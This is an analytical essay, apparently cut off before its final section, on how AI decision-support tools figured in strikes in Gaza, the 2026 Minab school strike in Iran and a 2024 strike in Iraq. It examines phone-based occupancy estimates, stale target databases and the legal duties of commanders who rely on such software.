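According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, the military also says that intelligence staff often did not see the later stages of planning, so some witnesses may have mistaken an early estimate for the one that commanders finally approved. This could explain some of the highest figures. A witness in *NAZA* said that commanders had approved a strike that might kill 500 civilians, but the military denies ever planning or approving anything close to that. The film-makers say that some of their sources took part in final approvals.

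### Counting residents by their phones

Whether a strike fell below the limit depended on how many people the military thought were in the building. Seventeen soldiers and officials told the Times that intelligence officers routinely used a simple model when they had nothing better. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels. Officers then assumed that people had left every building at the same rate:

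estimated occupants = prewar residents × share of the sector's residents who remain

Human Rights Watch found what appears to be data from this system in the source code of the Israeli military's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. The data covered the same 620 blocks, and its population figures matched a census from about ten years earlier. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* notes that more than a quarter of Gaza's people were not yet born when that census was taken.

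Even an accurate figure for a sector can be wrong for every building in it. Suppose a sector has 50 houses, each home to a family of ten, and 40 of the families leave. The phone data correctly show that 20% of residents remain, so the model estimates two people in each house, when 40 houses are empty and the other ten still have ten people each.

The military often struck militants when they were at home, and in this example every man at home is in one of the ten full houses. A strike on any of these men would endanger his nine relatives, but the model's estimate is two occupants in total. With a limit of five, an officer could approve all ten strikes. The error would matter less if the military chose houses at random, because the estimates would be right on average.

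Just Security compares the model to the Allies' use of serial numbers to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. Allied statisticians estimated that Germany was making 246 tanks a month, and German records later showed 245. But the statisticians needed only a total, while a commander needs to know who is in a particular house.

Several other problems affect the estimates:

- **Power and network cuts.** A person with a dead phone looks like someone who has left.
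- **Imprecise locations.** A phone that seems to be in one neighbourhood may be in the next, which can push an estimate up or down.
- **Crowding.** Displaced people often move in with relatives, but the model starts from the building's prewar residents.
- **Delay.** In one strike on a money changer, officers had last checked his location seven hours earlier. The strike killed two women, and he was no longer there.

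The Malaka family's house in Gaza City shows how large the error could be. Sixteen people lived there before the war, but 52 were inside when Israel struck it on 16 November 2023. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. The military said it was aiming at a tunnel. Most of the neighbourhood had left. If 20% of the area's residents had stayed, for example, the model would have estimated that about three people were in the house. Phone service had also failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so tracing the residents' phones might have found nobody. Kingsley and his colleagues did not have the military's actual estimate for the house, so the comparison is a reconstruction.

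A soldier described an even cruder version to the Post. His unit had to estimate civilian casualties for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The software used phones connecting to a nearby tower to count the people in a district, then divided that count by the number thought to live there. It showed a green light if occupancy was 25% or less, and a commander then decided whether to bomb.

The soldier complained that this ignored children, who often have no phone. The size of that error depends on how the software turned phone counts into occupancy estimates, which he did not explain. Gaza had about 1.04 million mobile subscriptions for 2.3 million people, or 0.45 per person. If the software counted each phone as one person, a district that nobody had left would appear 45% occupied, and a reading of 25% would mean that about 55% of residents were still there. Comparing phone use with its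 prewar level, as the Times describes, would avoid most of this problem.

The green light also did not show how many people were at risk. At 25% occupancy, a house with eight registered residents would have two people inside and a tower with 200 would have 50, but both would get a green light. The "below approval threshold" message discussed earlier also omits this number.

The military had better methods, such as hacking a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or tracing the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. The Post's sources also described software that used drone footage along with phone signals. But seven officials and soldiers told the Times that officers often lacked the time for careful surveillance, particularly for low-ranking targets. From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their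 Israeli counterparts that the phone model was producing badly wrong estimates. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use drones more, with little effect for at least several weeks.

The IDF told The Guardian that it uses various methods to get the most accurate assessment possible in the circumstances. Its statement to the Times did not address questions about the model. The IDF could check the model's accuracy by counting the dead after strikes, but 11 officers said it rarely did.

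The method apparently remained in use in 2025. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) cites two intelligence sources who said the army was marking neighbourhoods green when its software estimated that no more than 20% of residents remained. One said his whole area in Khan Younis was green although it clearly had not emptied. A strike on one school killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there.

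### Why so many civilians died

By September 2026, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 73,000 Palestinian deaths, without separating civilians from fighters. According to The Times of Israel, Israeli military officials believe the total is largely accurate and estimate that two to three civilians died for every fighter, which would mean roughly 49,000 to 55,000 civilian deaths. These totals do not show which deaths followed an AI recommendation.

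The testimony contains four explanations: officers deferred to AI, commanders raised the casualty limits, the occupancy estimates were wrong, and software supplied far more targets. A rough calculation helps compare them. One of +972's officers described a typical house as containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If 100 strikes on such houses killed everyone inside, and ten of the 100 marked men were civilians, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians.

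- Identifying every man correctly would prevent ten strikes and save 110 civilians.
- A limit of five, with accurate occupancy figures, would prevent all 100 strikes.
- The same limit would prevent none of them if the phone model cut ten civilians to two.

In this example, the higher limit and accurate occupancy figures matter equally, and both matter much more than the identification errors. The number of targets multiplies the effects of all these factors. An officer told +972 that Israel did not routinely track junior militants before the war. Without software to name them, the military would have had fewer chances to apply a limit of 20 to strikes on them.

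The evidence is strongest for the raised limits, because the orders are dated and the Times confirmed them. The first order came within hours of the Hamas attack, about two weeks before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. On 10 October 2023, Israel killed Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, and 20 members of his extended family without warning. When it bombed his home in 2014, it first made two phone calls and fired a warning projectile, and everyone escaped. The military had known about him since at least 2014, so it did not need AI to identify him.

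Changes to the limit on civilian deaths also affected what officers could do with the same software. One officer said that when the limit fell to five, attacking became "really difficult" because they could not bomb a house with a whole family at home. The sources for +972's 2025 investigation likewise blamed lenient policy for the mass killing of civilians, though they thought the occupancy algorithm was terrible.

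Poor data on how many people were in a building can explain strikes such as the one on the Malaka house. The stated target there was a tunnel, so Lavender was probably not used. Without the estimate of civilian deaths for each strike, however, nobody can tell how often officers failed to foresee the deaths because the data were bad, and how often they expected the deaths and accepted them.

The effect of target numbers is harder to isolate. The air force used up much of its vetted target bank within days, and commanders pressed officers for more. One officer told +972 that on days without enough targets, they lowered the cutoff score. Another said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets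 in Gaza* (2023), but that figure doesn't show how many of them the software had suggested. The military's best-known claim is that its software produced 100 targets a day when analysts used to find 50 a year, but *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that this referred to the 2021 war and to proposed targets, not strikes.

The timing of Lavender's role is also unclear because the sources' accounts conflict. One officer told +972 that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save bombs. Yet the army reportedly gave officers permission to rely on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. If both statements are right, most of these strikes took place before that approval. Another source said that the expansion to everyone marked by Lavender came weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza.

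Some causes of civilian harm had little to do with AI. Israel relied heavily on large bombs, sometimes when a smaller one could have killed the target. The military says Hamas endangers civilians by operating among them and beneath their homes. The six officers partly agreed, but said the army also routinely chose to bomb suspected militants in homes where no military activity was taking place.

### Fast approvals and reluctant officers

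Approving a target in 20 seconds does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which Israeli personnel were more reluctant to act on an AI's information than on an analyst's. The experiments compared two sources of advice, whereas none of the officers described how quickly they would have approved the same junior targets from an analyst's list, and they might have spent 20 seconds on those too.

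The officers' trust in Lavender may not have mattered much. They said they were expected to treat its output almost as an order, and that their superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. One defended the quick checks by arguing that junior militants were not worth an intelligence officer's time. He knew the software made mistakes and was willing to accept them. Participants in the simulated strikes faced no comparable pressure from superiors.

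One officer told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He was not comparing it with an analyst who had time to investigate.

Researchers could use the military's approval records to test whether officers were averse to AI. They would need to compare how often officers approved names from Lavender and names from analysts, within the same unit and week and for targets of similar rank. Officers could have been averse to AI and still have approved too many of Lavender's targets, as in the earlier example of 100 names.

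## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The school was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect their children.

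In the Minab strike, some staff reportedly expected their software to warn them about outdated intelligence, and apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. This mistake differs from the one in the accounts from Gaza, where officers accepted names that software had suggested.

The Pentagon has not released its investigation. The fullest account is a Bloomberg report from September 2026, which relied on officials familiar with the findings. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in the New Indian Express, describes each failure in that report. CNN reported in July that some warnings did exist, which complicates Bloomberg's account.

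### A school listed as a military site

The school building was once inside a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Between 2013 and 2016 a wall went up between the school and the IRGC naval base, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The two remained less than 100 yards apart. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a legitimate military target, as Just Security notes.

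Anyone who looked at the site again would have had good reason to question that label. Satellite images showed a separate entrance, a playground and sports markings, and the school had its own website. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, which draws on CNN's reporting, mentions December 2025 surveillance showing dozens of people in the courtyard. Images from that month would have been less than 90 days old on the day of the strike, recent enough to use under the 2015 rules for estimating civilian harm.

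One intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a tool not connected to the main targeting database, where the label stayed the same. So the US military had the information it needed, but the people preparing the strike did not see it. Software that compares records could have helped only if it had access to both systems.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to Bloomberg's sources, staff had only days to assess and approve the targets because negotiations had collapsed shortly before the assault.

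Analysts could not update every record in time, so they started with mobile and higher-threat targets and left most fixed sites unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). This order makes sense if the main worry is that a target will move, but it does little to protect civilians, because a building that has stood in the same place for ten years may have become a school in that time.

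The databases carried warnings that some records were old and needed review. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises CNN's account, in which three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

These warnings were about the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so the same warning may have applied to a large part of the list. In that case, it would not have helped commanders choose which sites to check first. It was still a reason to postpone strikes on unchecked fixed sites, because a target such as a naval base would probably still have been there a week later.

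The warnings also weaken one defence of the people who reviewed the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared old and new satellite images. That may be true of reviewers who saw only the label, but it is not true of commanders who knew it was old.

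### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted communications in one program. It also classifies targets and recommends weapons. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets.

Maven includes Claude, Anthropic's language model, but accounts of Claude's role differ. Military Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither account shows what, if anything, Claude did with the record for the school.

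It is also unclear whether Maven recommended the building. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes the claim that it did to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express reports more cautiously that the old classification entered the targeting process and that Maven helped to combine information and prioritise targets. In a July letter (Sen. Kaine's office, 2026), Senator Tim Kaine refers to "preselected lists of targets" that included the school. If Maven did recommend the building, it probably repeated a mistake already in the database.

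The better-supported claim is that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on Maven. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, again citing Bloomberg, reports that these staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence.

Earlier, in March, officials had told The New York Times that the error was probably a common human one and was unlikely to have come from new technology. Former military officials told Semafor much the same. These statements are compatible with Bloomberg's account, in which people made the original error and left it in the database for years, and other people wrongly trusted software to find it.

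Military Times also reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. That figure has little bearing on Minab because no published account describes Maven misreading an image of the school.

### When no warning appears

An officer who receives a bad recommendation can ask for the source data, compare it with drone video, or remember that the system was wrong last week, but when a warning is missing, nothing on the screen prompts her to check. The experiments with aircraft, robots and video labels tested how people respond to explicit advice, so they offer little guidance on how often officers fail to notice a problem that the system didn't flag.

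How much reassurance the absence of a warning should give depends on how often the software catches the problem. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, all from old records, and 20 of them are now civilian sites. If the software flags a share *d* of those 20 and never raises a false alarm, the chance that an unflagged target is civilian is:

20 × (1 − *d*) ÷ (20 × (1 − *d*) + 980)

| Share of civilian sites the software flags | Civilian sites left without a warning | Chance that an unflagged target is civilian |
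|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 10 | 1.0% |
| None, because it does not check | 20 | 2.0% |

Staff who believe they have the software in the first row, but have the software in the last, will underestimate the risk by a factor of five. An officer reviewing a single unflagged target cannot tell which one is in use, because the screen looks the same with either. Someone reviewing the whole list could tell, because 1,000 old records with no warnings would suggest that the software was not checking them.

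Human review did not fill the gap. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders all had a role in the process, and investigators reportedly found high confidence in the military label throughout. If five reviewers each miss half of such errors, and do so independently, all five will miss the same error only about 3% of the time:

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

But reviewers who all start from the same database entry are not independent. If none of them checks the entry against another source, five reviewers are hardly more likely than one to catch an error in it.

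### A casualty estimate for the wrong building

The mistaken label would also have distorted the casualty estimate. Analysts count civilians in and around the target, but they have no reason to count schoolchildren in a building they believe belongs to the IRGC. The school had 264 students, according to an Iranian education ministry spokesman quoted by NBC News. Analysts who knew the building was a school would have started their estimate for a strike on a school day from a number close to that, while analysts relying on the mistaken label could have counted no civilians inside.

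(The Pentagon has not released its estimate for the strike, so the zero is an inference from how the method works.)

The assessment of military advantage was wrong too. A commander who believed that the building was part of a naval base would have credited the strike with an advantage that did not exist, and could have weighed the expected harm against it carefully and still approved the strike. With the right information, the commander would have had no proportionality judgment to make, because an ordinary school is not a lawful target however few casualties are expected.

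The correct label would have mattered even for a strike on the real base next door. Analysts would have had to check whether the weapon's effects could reach the pupils, and planners could have attacked at night, when the school was empty.

Adding the date when someone last confirmed the building's use to the screen would have been more useful than changing the wording or format of the casualty figure, because that change would not have exposed this error.

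### Cuts to the civilian-harm teams

The Pentagon also had specialists whose work included looking for civilians near proposed targets. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes their programme, which launched in 2022 and called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer study of the risks before an attack. About 200 people once worked on it. Former personnel say the Trump administration eliminated around 90% of the programme.

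Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. In an October letter published by Rep. Crow's office (2026), members of Congress said that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, already down to nine staff a year earlier, now had seven.

A rough calculation shows what the cut could mean for a list of this size. Suppose the team had four 12-hour days to look at 1,000 targets. Ten people could spend about 29 minutes on each:

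10 × 48 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 28.8 minutes

Half an hour is enough to search for a school's website and compare two satellite images, but one person would have less than three minutes, which might not be enough.

A full team might still not have prevented the strike. Its members might have spent their time on other sites, or commanders might have overruled them, just as they reportedly set aside the warnings in the databases. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but that is a judgment about many operations and does not establish what would have happened at Minab. The cuts did remove people who had a reason to ask about the building's civilian use and did not have to produce more targets.

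### Palantir's reply

Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also says that nothing shows its software caused the error.

If Palantir has described the division of work correctly, Central Command's staff were relying on a check that Maven was never meant to perform. Someone still needed to tell them this, which the Pentagon could have done in training and Palantir could have done by marking each record as unchecked. The published accounts do not show whether either did.

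After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Staff had expected Maven to do something close to this already. No error rates for the new tools are public. If the tools cannot read the separate system that held the 2019 note, they could miss the same kind of evidence again, and users who know Maven now has such a check may be even less likely to look for it themselves.

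### The UN finding and the US response

On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. The mission found that the school itself was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

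The mission also judged that the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target went beyond negligence. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports its conclusion that the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. CNN's account of commanders who set warnings aside supports this more strongly than Bloomberg's account of staff who expected Maven to catch errors. Both accounts may be true, since an analyst could have honestly believed that the software had checked a record while a commander knew that nobody had.

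The mission says the US relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the Bloomberg and CNN reports focus on an old record of a military facility. US planners could have had both, but only the Pentagon's files would show which one led them to put the building on the target list.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that the use of outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

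The US government rejects the UN findings, which are not legally binding. A White House spokesperson said that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base. The satellite images showing a separate, walled-off school contradict him. President Trump has said that nobody attacked the school on purpose, and acknowledged in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been to blame.

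The Pentagon could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing what it knows. Its investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military had still not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review by early July. One US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace that review, but another of Cohen's sources said the two could have gone ahead together. The Straits Times reports in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that by October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, planned to hold the investigation's report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress included provisions to force its release.

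### The 2024 strike in Iraq

An earlier US strike shows how hard it can be to determine whether AI was involved. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike, in the Iraqi city of Al-Qaim, hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence.

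That same month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning algorithms had helped identify the targets. She told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, connected her statement to al-Rawi's death.

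When the journalists asked about the strike, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI at any point in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first, and an expert quoted in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* said it raised "every red flag I can think of".

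Moore's statement makes it likely that AI helped to select the target in Al-Qaim, but nobody has confirmed it. Confirmation would still not show that AI caused al-Rawi's death, because the software might have correctly identified a military target, and the mistake might have been failing to notice a student standing beside it. US forces also said a secondary explosion caused some of the damage in the area, according to Airwars' record of the incident.

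Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US military assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the Maven computer-vision programme, already puts a standard label on AI-generated intelligence. If the military kept those labels in its strike records, investigators could at least tell which civilian deaths followed the use of AI-generated intelligence.

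## What the law asks of a commander who uses AI estimates

The law of armed conflict doesn't ban commanders from using AI to prepare a strike, and it sets no maximum error rate. The rules on proportionality and precautions apply in the same way whether or not planners use AI. Lawyers disagree about which parts of the judgment a commander may leave to software and how much the commander must check before acting on the result.

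### Verdicts and facts

The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock distinguishes decision-support systems that would recommend a verdict on whether a strike is proportionate from those that only supply information, such as the number of civilians in a building. For the rocket officer's apartment building, the first kind might display "proportionate" and the second "six residents at risk".

Woodcock considers verdict systems unsuitable for judging proportionality, even if someone could build one. A machine-learning system assesses a strike by comparing it with the cases in its training data, but the law requires each strike to be judged in its own circumstances. Civilian deaths and military advantage also have no common unit, so commanders must weigh them using the training and experience they share with other commanders. She adds that the judgment involves valuing human life, which software cannot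 do. She draws on the Martens Clause, a treaty provision from 1899 that protects people in war through "the principles of humanity" in cases other treaties don't cover.

Her point about training data is the most convincing. Developers can teach software to recognise tanks by showing it correctly labelled photographs. They have no comparable collection of strikes labelled "excessive", because experts agree only on extreme cases. They would probably have to use past approvals instead, and the software would learn to predict what commanders used to approve. If those commanders had routinely accepted 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, the software would classify that as proportionate.

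The argument about valuing life is harder to test. Officers can value life and still disagree widely, as their answers about the enemy headquarters showed. But Woodcock thinks the rule requires a certain quality of reasoning as well as a limit on harm, so her case doesn't depend on humans getting better results. For her, asking whether machines "comply better" leaves out part of the obligation. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, similarly oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than people do. However, if verdict software led to fewer civilian deaths, families living near targets would have good reason to prefer it.

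Woodcock thinks that information systems influence the judgment too, because choosing which facts to show is itself a judgment. For example, software might be trained on past strikes in which analysts assumed that armed men of a certain age were fighters. It might then leave three armed shopkeepers out of the civilian count, so that the commander sees six civilians at risk instead of nine. The screen would not show that the software had classified the shopkeepers as fighters, which is a legal judgment. She argues that commanders need at least a basic understanding of how the system works, an explanation of each output and a justification for how they used it.

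Systems that supply information may be more dangerous than those that give advice, because an officer who distrusts a machine's moral advice, as some participants with a robot adviser did, may still accept a figure such as "six residents" without question. The mistaken label on the Minab school was also information in a database rather than a recommendation.

### Precautions come first

Jessica Dorsey, who co-wrote *Testing the Limits*, argues that AI extends an old military habit of replacing judgment with numbers. She traces it to the Vietnam War, when the US Hamlet Evaluation System used subjective and sometimes manipulated reports to score progress in controlling the countryside. She worries that commanders will anchor on casualty thresholds and that officers who rely on software will lose the ability to judge without it. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*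 (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that such systems can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement, and so do not merely assist people.

Dorsey's main legal point is that the proportionality judgment comes last. She treats it as a final safeguard, which matters only once the attacker has taken every feasible precaution and still expects to harm civilians. A screen that shows one plan, with six expected deaths and a recommendation to strike, makes it easy for the commander to skip to that last step. Suppose the same bomb would kill only two residents after eight in the morning, when most people have left for work, and the targeted officer will be there until noon. If waiting has little military downside, the commander must wait, even if six deaths would not be excessive. The commander can't do that without knowing that the later strike is possible, so showing only the software's preferred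 plan can prevent the commander from meeting this duty.

The evidence for her claim about numbers is weaker. Experiments have not shown that casualty figures or approval limits anchor commanders. Numbers can also restrain people, as numerical probabilities did in Friedman's experiments and a limit of five deaths reportedly did in Gaza. Dorsey's evidence on lost skills includes a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI, but nobody has shown the same effect in officers who approve strikes.

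Her argument fits the Gaza testimony better. An officer who believes he may accept 20 civilian deaths for any fighter is applying a number instead of judging proportionality, whether the number came from AI or from a general.

### Is an AI estimate different from a table?

The ICRC holds that only people can make the legal determination, but that they can use machine output when making it. Planners have to consider the information available from all sources, and a well-designed system could help them meet that duty. However, the ICRC considers it unlikely that commanders have met it if they rely on a single system's output, for example to decide that a building is a military target. Users must be able to understand and challenge the output, and have enough time to do so.

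One reply is that commanders have relied on calculated casualty estimates for decades and still made the decisions themselves, even though few of them could have reproduced the weapons tests behind those estimates. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, notes a related argument from Israel, which says that it verifies targets the same way it would without AI.

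The reply is right that the law allows calculation, and Dorsey accepts that software can support a commander's judgment. But an analyst who questions a manual estimate of 3.75 casualties can trace it to 15 people multiplied by a factor of 0.25. The ICRC points out that a machine-learning system builds its own rules from data and can fail in ways that nobody anticipated in testing, which makes its mistakes harder to find.

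Simple models can also be unreliable. The phone model in Gaza was a single multiplication that any officer could follow, and it still gave badly wrong estimates. Comparing a model's past estimates with actual tolls is a better test, whether the model is simple or complex, but no army appears to have published such a comparison.

The ICRC's position also depends on officers who can and will scrutinise what they see. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* argues that the law assumes an idealised decision-maker who stays aware of what the technology produces. Real people vary in how well they resist bad advice. West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice about aircraft, but wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. A rule that a human must decide is therefore not enough on its own, because an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds formally complies with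 it.

### Which errors break the law?

Each of the main mistakes that people make with AI estimates bears on a different duty:

| Error | Duty at stake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a wrong estimate | To make reasonable use of the available information | A commander accepts an estimate of 12 people in a building, although a resident has just reported 29 |
| Rejecting a better estimate | To take feasible precautions to reduce harm | Software warns of a clinic next door, and a commander ignores it because it comes from a machine |
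| Failing to verify | To do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military | An officer checks only that a name on the list belongs to a man |
| Treating a threshold as the legal test | To judge whether the harm would be excessive | A commander accepts four civilian deaths to kill a lone sentry because the limit is five |

A mistake is not automatically a breach, but the commander who accepted the estimate of 12 had a conflicting report and should have followed it up.

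Rejecting an AI's advice to strike is lawful. Aversion to AI becomes a legal problem when an officer dismisses a warning or a higher casualty estimate and attacks anyway. The experiment with Israeli personnel measured approval of strikes, so the aversion it found mostly raises no legal problem. Researchers could test whether officers also discount an AI's warning about civilians by comparing their responses to it with their responses to an identical warning from an analyst.

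### When reliance is reasonable

Wolf's analysis of the duty to verify is the most useful guide here, although he writes about identifying targets, not counting civilians. He divides the process into deciding which group the attacker may lawfully target, choosing a method and a set of features for recognising its members, applying them to individuals, and then finding those individuals. He argues that the duty covers every stage because a mistake at any of them can kill a civilian. In one of his examples, planners carefully establish that a factory is a military target, then order the pilots to attack from too high up to distinguish it from civilian factories.

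Errors add up across the stages. If a list is right about 90% of the names on it, and the phone that the military tracks is with the right man 90% of the time, the chance that both are right is:

0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

This assumes the two kinds of error are independent. An officer who has heard only the first figure would expect ten wrong strikes in 100, but the true number is about 19.

For Wolf, the first precaution is to measure how often the system marks civilians as targets. Without that figure, an army can't tell how much more checking it needs. He then asks whether each possible check is feasible, which he takes to mean that its benefit to civilians outweighs the disadvantage to the military. Suppose an extra check would halve the errors on a list of 1,000 names. If 200 of the names are wrong, the check would spare 100 people, and if ten are wrong, it would spare five. The law might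 require the army to accept a long delay for the check in the first case, but only a short one in the second.

An army also needs to measure how many mistakes its human check catches, because it could truthfully claim that a human had confirmed every target even if the check missed most mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 names on a target list belong to civilians, and 95 of those civilians are men. Confirming that each target is male would leave 95 mistakes on the list. If officers instead listened to each person's phone calls for evidence of a military role, and this caught 60% of the mistakes, 40 would remain.

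The same reasoning applies to casualty estimates. In the evacuated apartment block, a commander who knows that the power is off has a specific reason to doubt the phone-based estimate of 12. If there is time for a drone flight before the command post moves, it would be hard to defend relying on that estimate without checking it. If the enemy were about to launch a missile from the building, the commander might have no time to check. It would then be safer to assume that 29 people were inside and ask whether stopping the missile justified the expected harm to them.

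This approach lets attackers plan so many strikes that nobody has time to check them, then use the lack of time as an excuse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker who chooses a faster method cannot use the resulting time pressure to justify skipping precautions. This rule seems right for fixed sites such as the one in Minab, which analysts could have checked long before the war. It is harder to apply when a fast strike would save lives, for instance by destroying launchers before they fire on a city.

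### Could ignoring a better tool be unlawful?

The duty of precaution can also count against a commander who refuses to use AI. Shoker and Dorsey, who are critical of AI targeting, argue that technology can raise the legal standard by making further precautions feasible. Wolf treats the choice of method itself as a precaution and sees no inherent reason for AI to misidentify more civilians than people do.

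Suppose tests in similar conditions show that 15 of every 100 people analysts mark as targets are civilians, and that a new system reduces this to five. An army that has the system but keeps using analysts alone puts ten more civilians at risk for every 100 targets. If switching would take little money or effort, distrust of machines would be a poor legal defence for not using the system.

The case for a duty to consult AI tools is strongest for those that look for civilians. A commander who has a working program that searches for schools near a target, but doesn't take two minutes to run it, has probably failed to do everything feasible. The duty doesn't extend to accepting the program's results, because the commander may know, for example, that a school it found closed last year.

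The argument holds only if the tool is better in the conditions where the army will use it, and developers' claims don't establish that. Greater accuracy also protects fewer people if the army responds by attacking more targets. For example, analysts with a 15% error rate would wrongly mark 15 civilians among 100 targets, while software with a 5% error rate would wrongly mark 50 among 1,000.

### More lawful targets

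The law of armed conflict prohibits some attacks and permits others but doesn't require any. Armies have usually attacked fewer targets than the law allowed, for moral or practical reasons or because they couldn't find them all. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany call this restraint and argue that AI erodes it, even when every target is lawful, by removing the practical limit.

Shereshevsky illustrates the scale by comparing analysts who find 100 lawful targets in a year with software that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose each strike would kill two civilians and no strike would be disproportionate. Attacking all the analysts' targets would kill 200 civilians, while attacking only a tenth of the software's targets would kill 3,650. The proportionality rule would not prevent the higher toll, because it applies to each attack separately.

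Several responses are possible, including a stricter version of the proportionality rule for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal when expected civilian harm passes a fixed threshold, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" would be hard to define. The change might also encourage defenders to place more fighters and equipment among civilians, in which case it would fail. He adds that nobody knows whether armies fighting a bitter urban war without the software would cause much less destruction.

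Evidence from Gaza offers some support for both the argument and the doubt. Commanders demanded more targets when the vetted list ran short, which suggests that the supply of targets had been a constraint. But they had already raised the limits on civilian deaths before the reported approval of Lavender's lists.

A threshold for each strike would also not limit total deaths. With a limit of five, the army in the example could still carry out 1,825 strikes that each killed four civilians, or 7,300 deaths in all. The special rule might also be easy to avoid if an analyst could copy the software's suggestion into a report under their own name. If the rule covered every kind of decision-support system, it could discourage armies from using programs that search for civilians, but a version that covered only software that proposes targets would avoid this.

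### Safeguards before and after a strike

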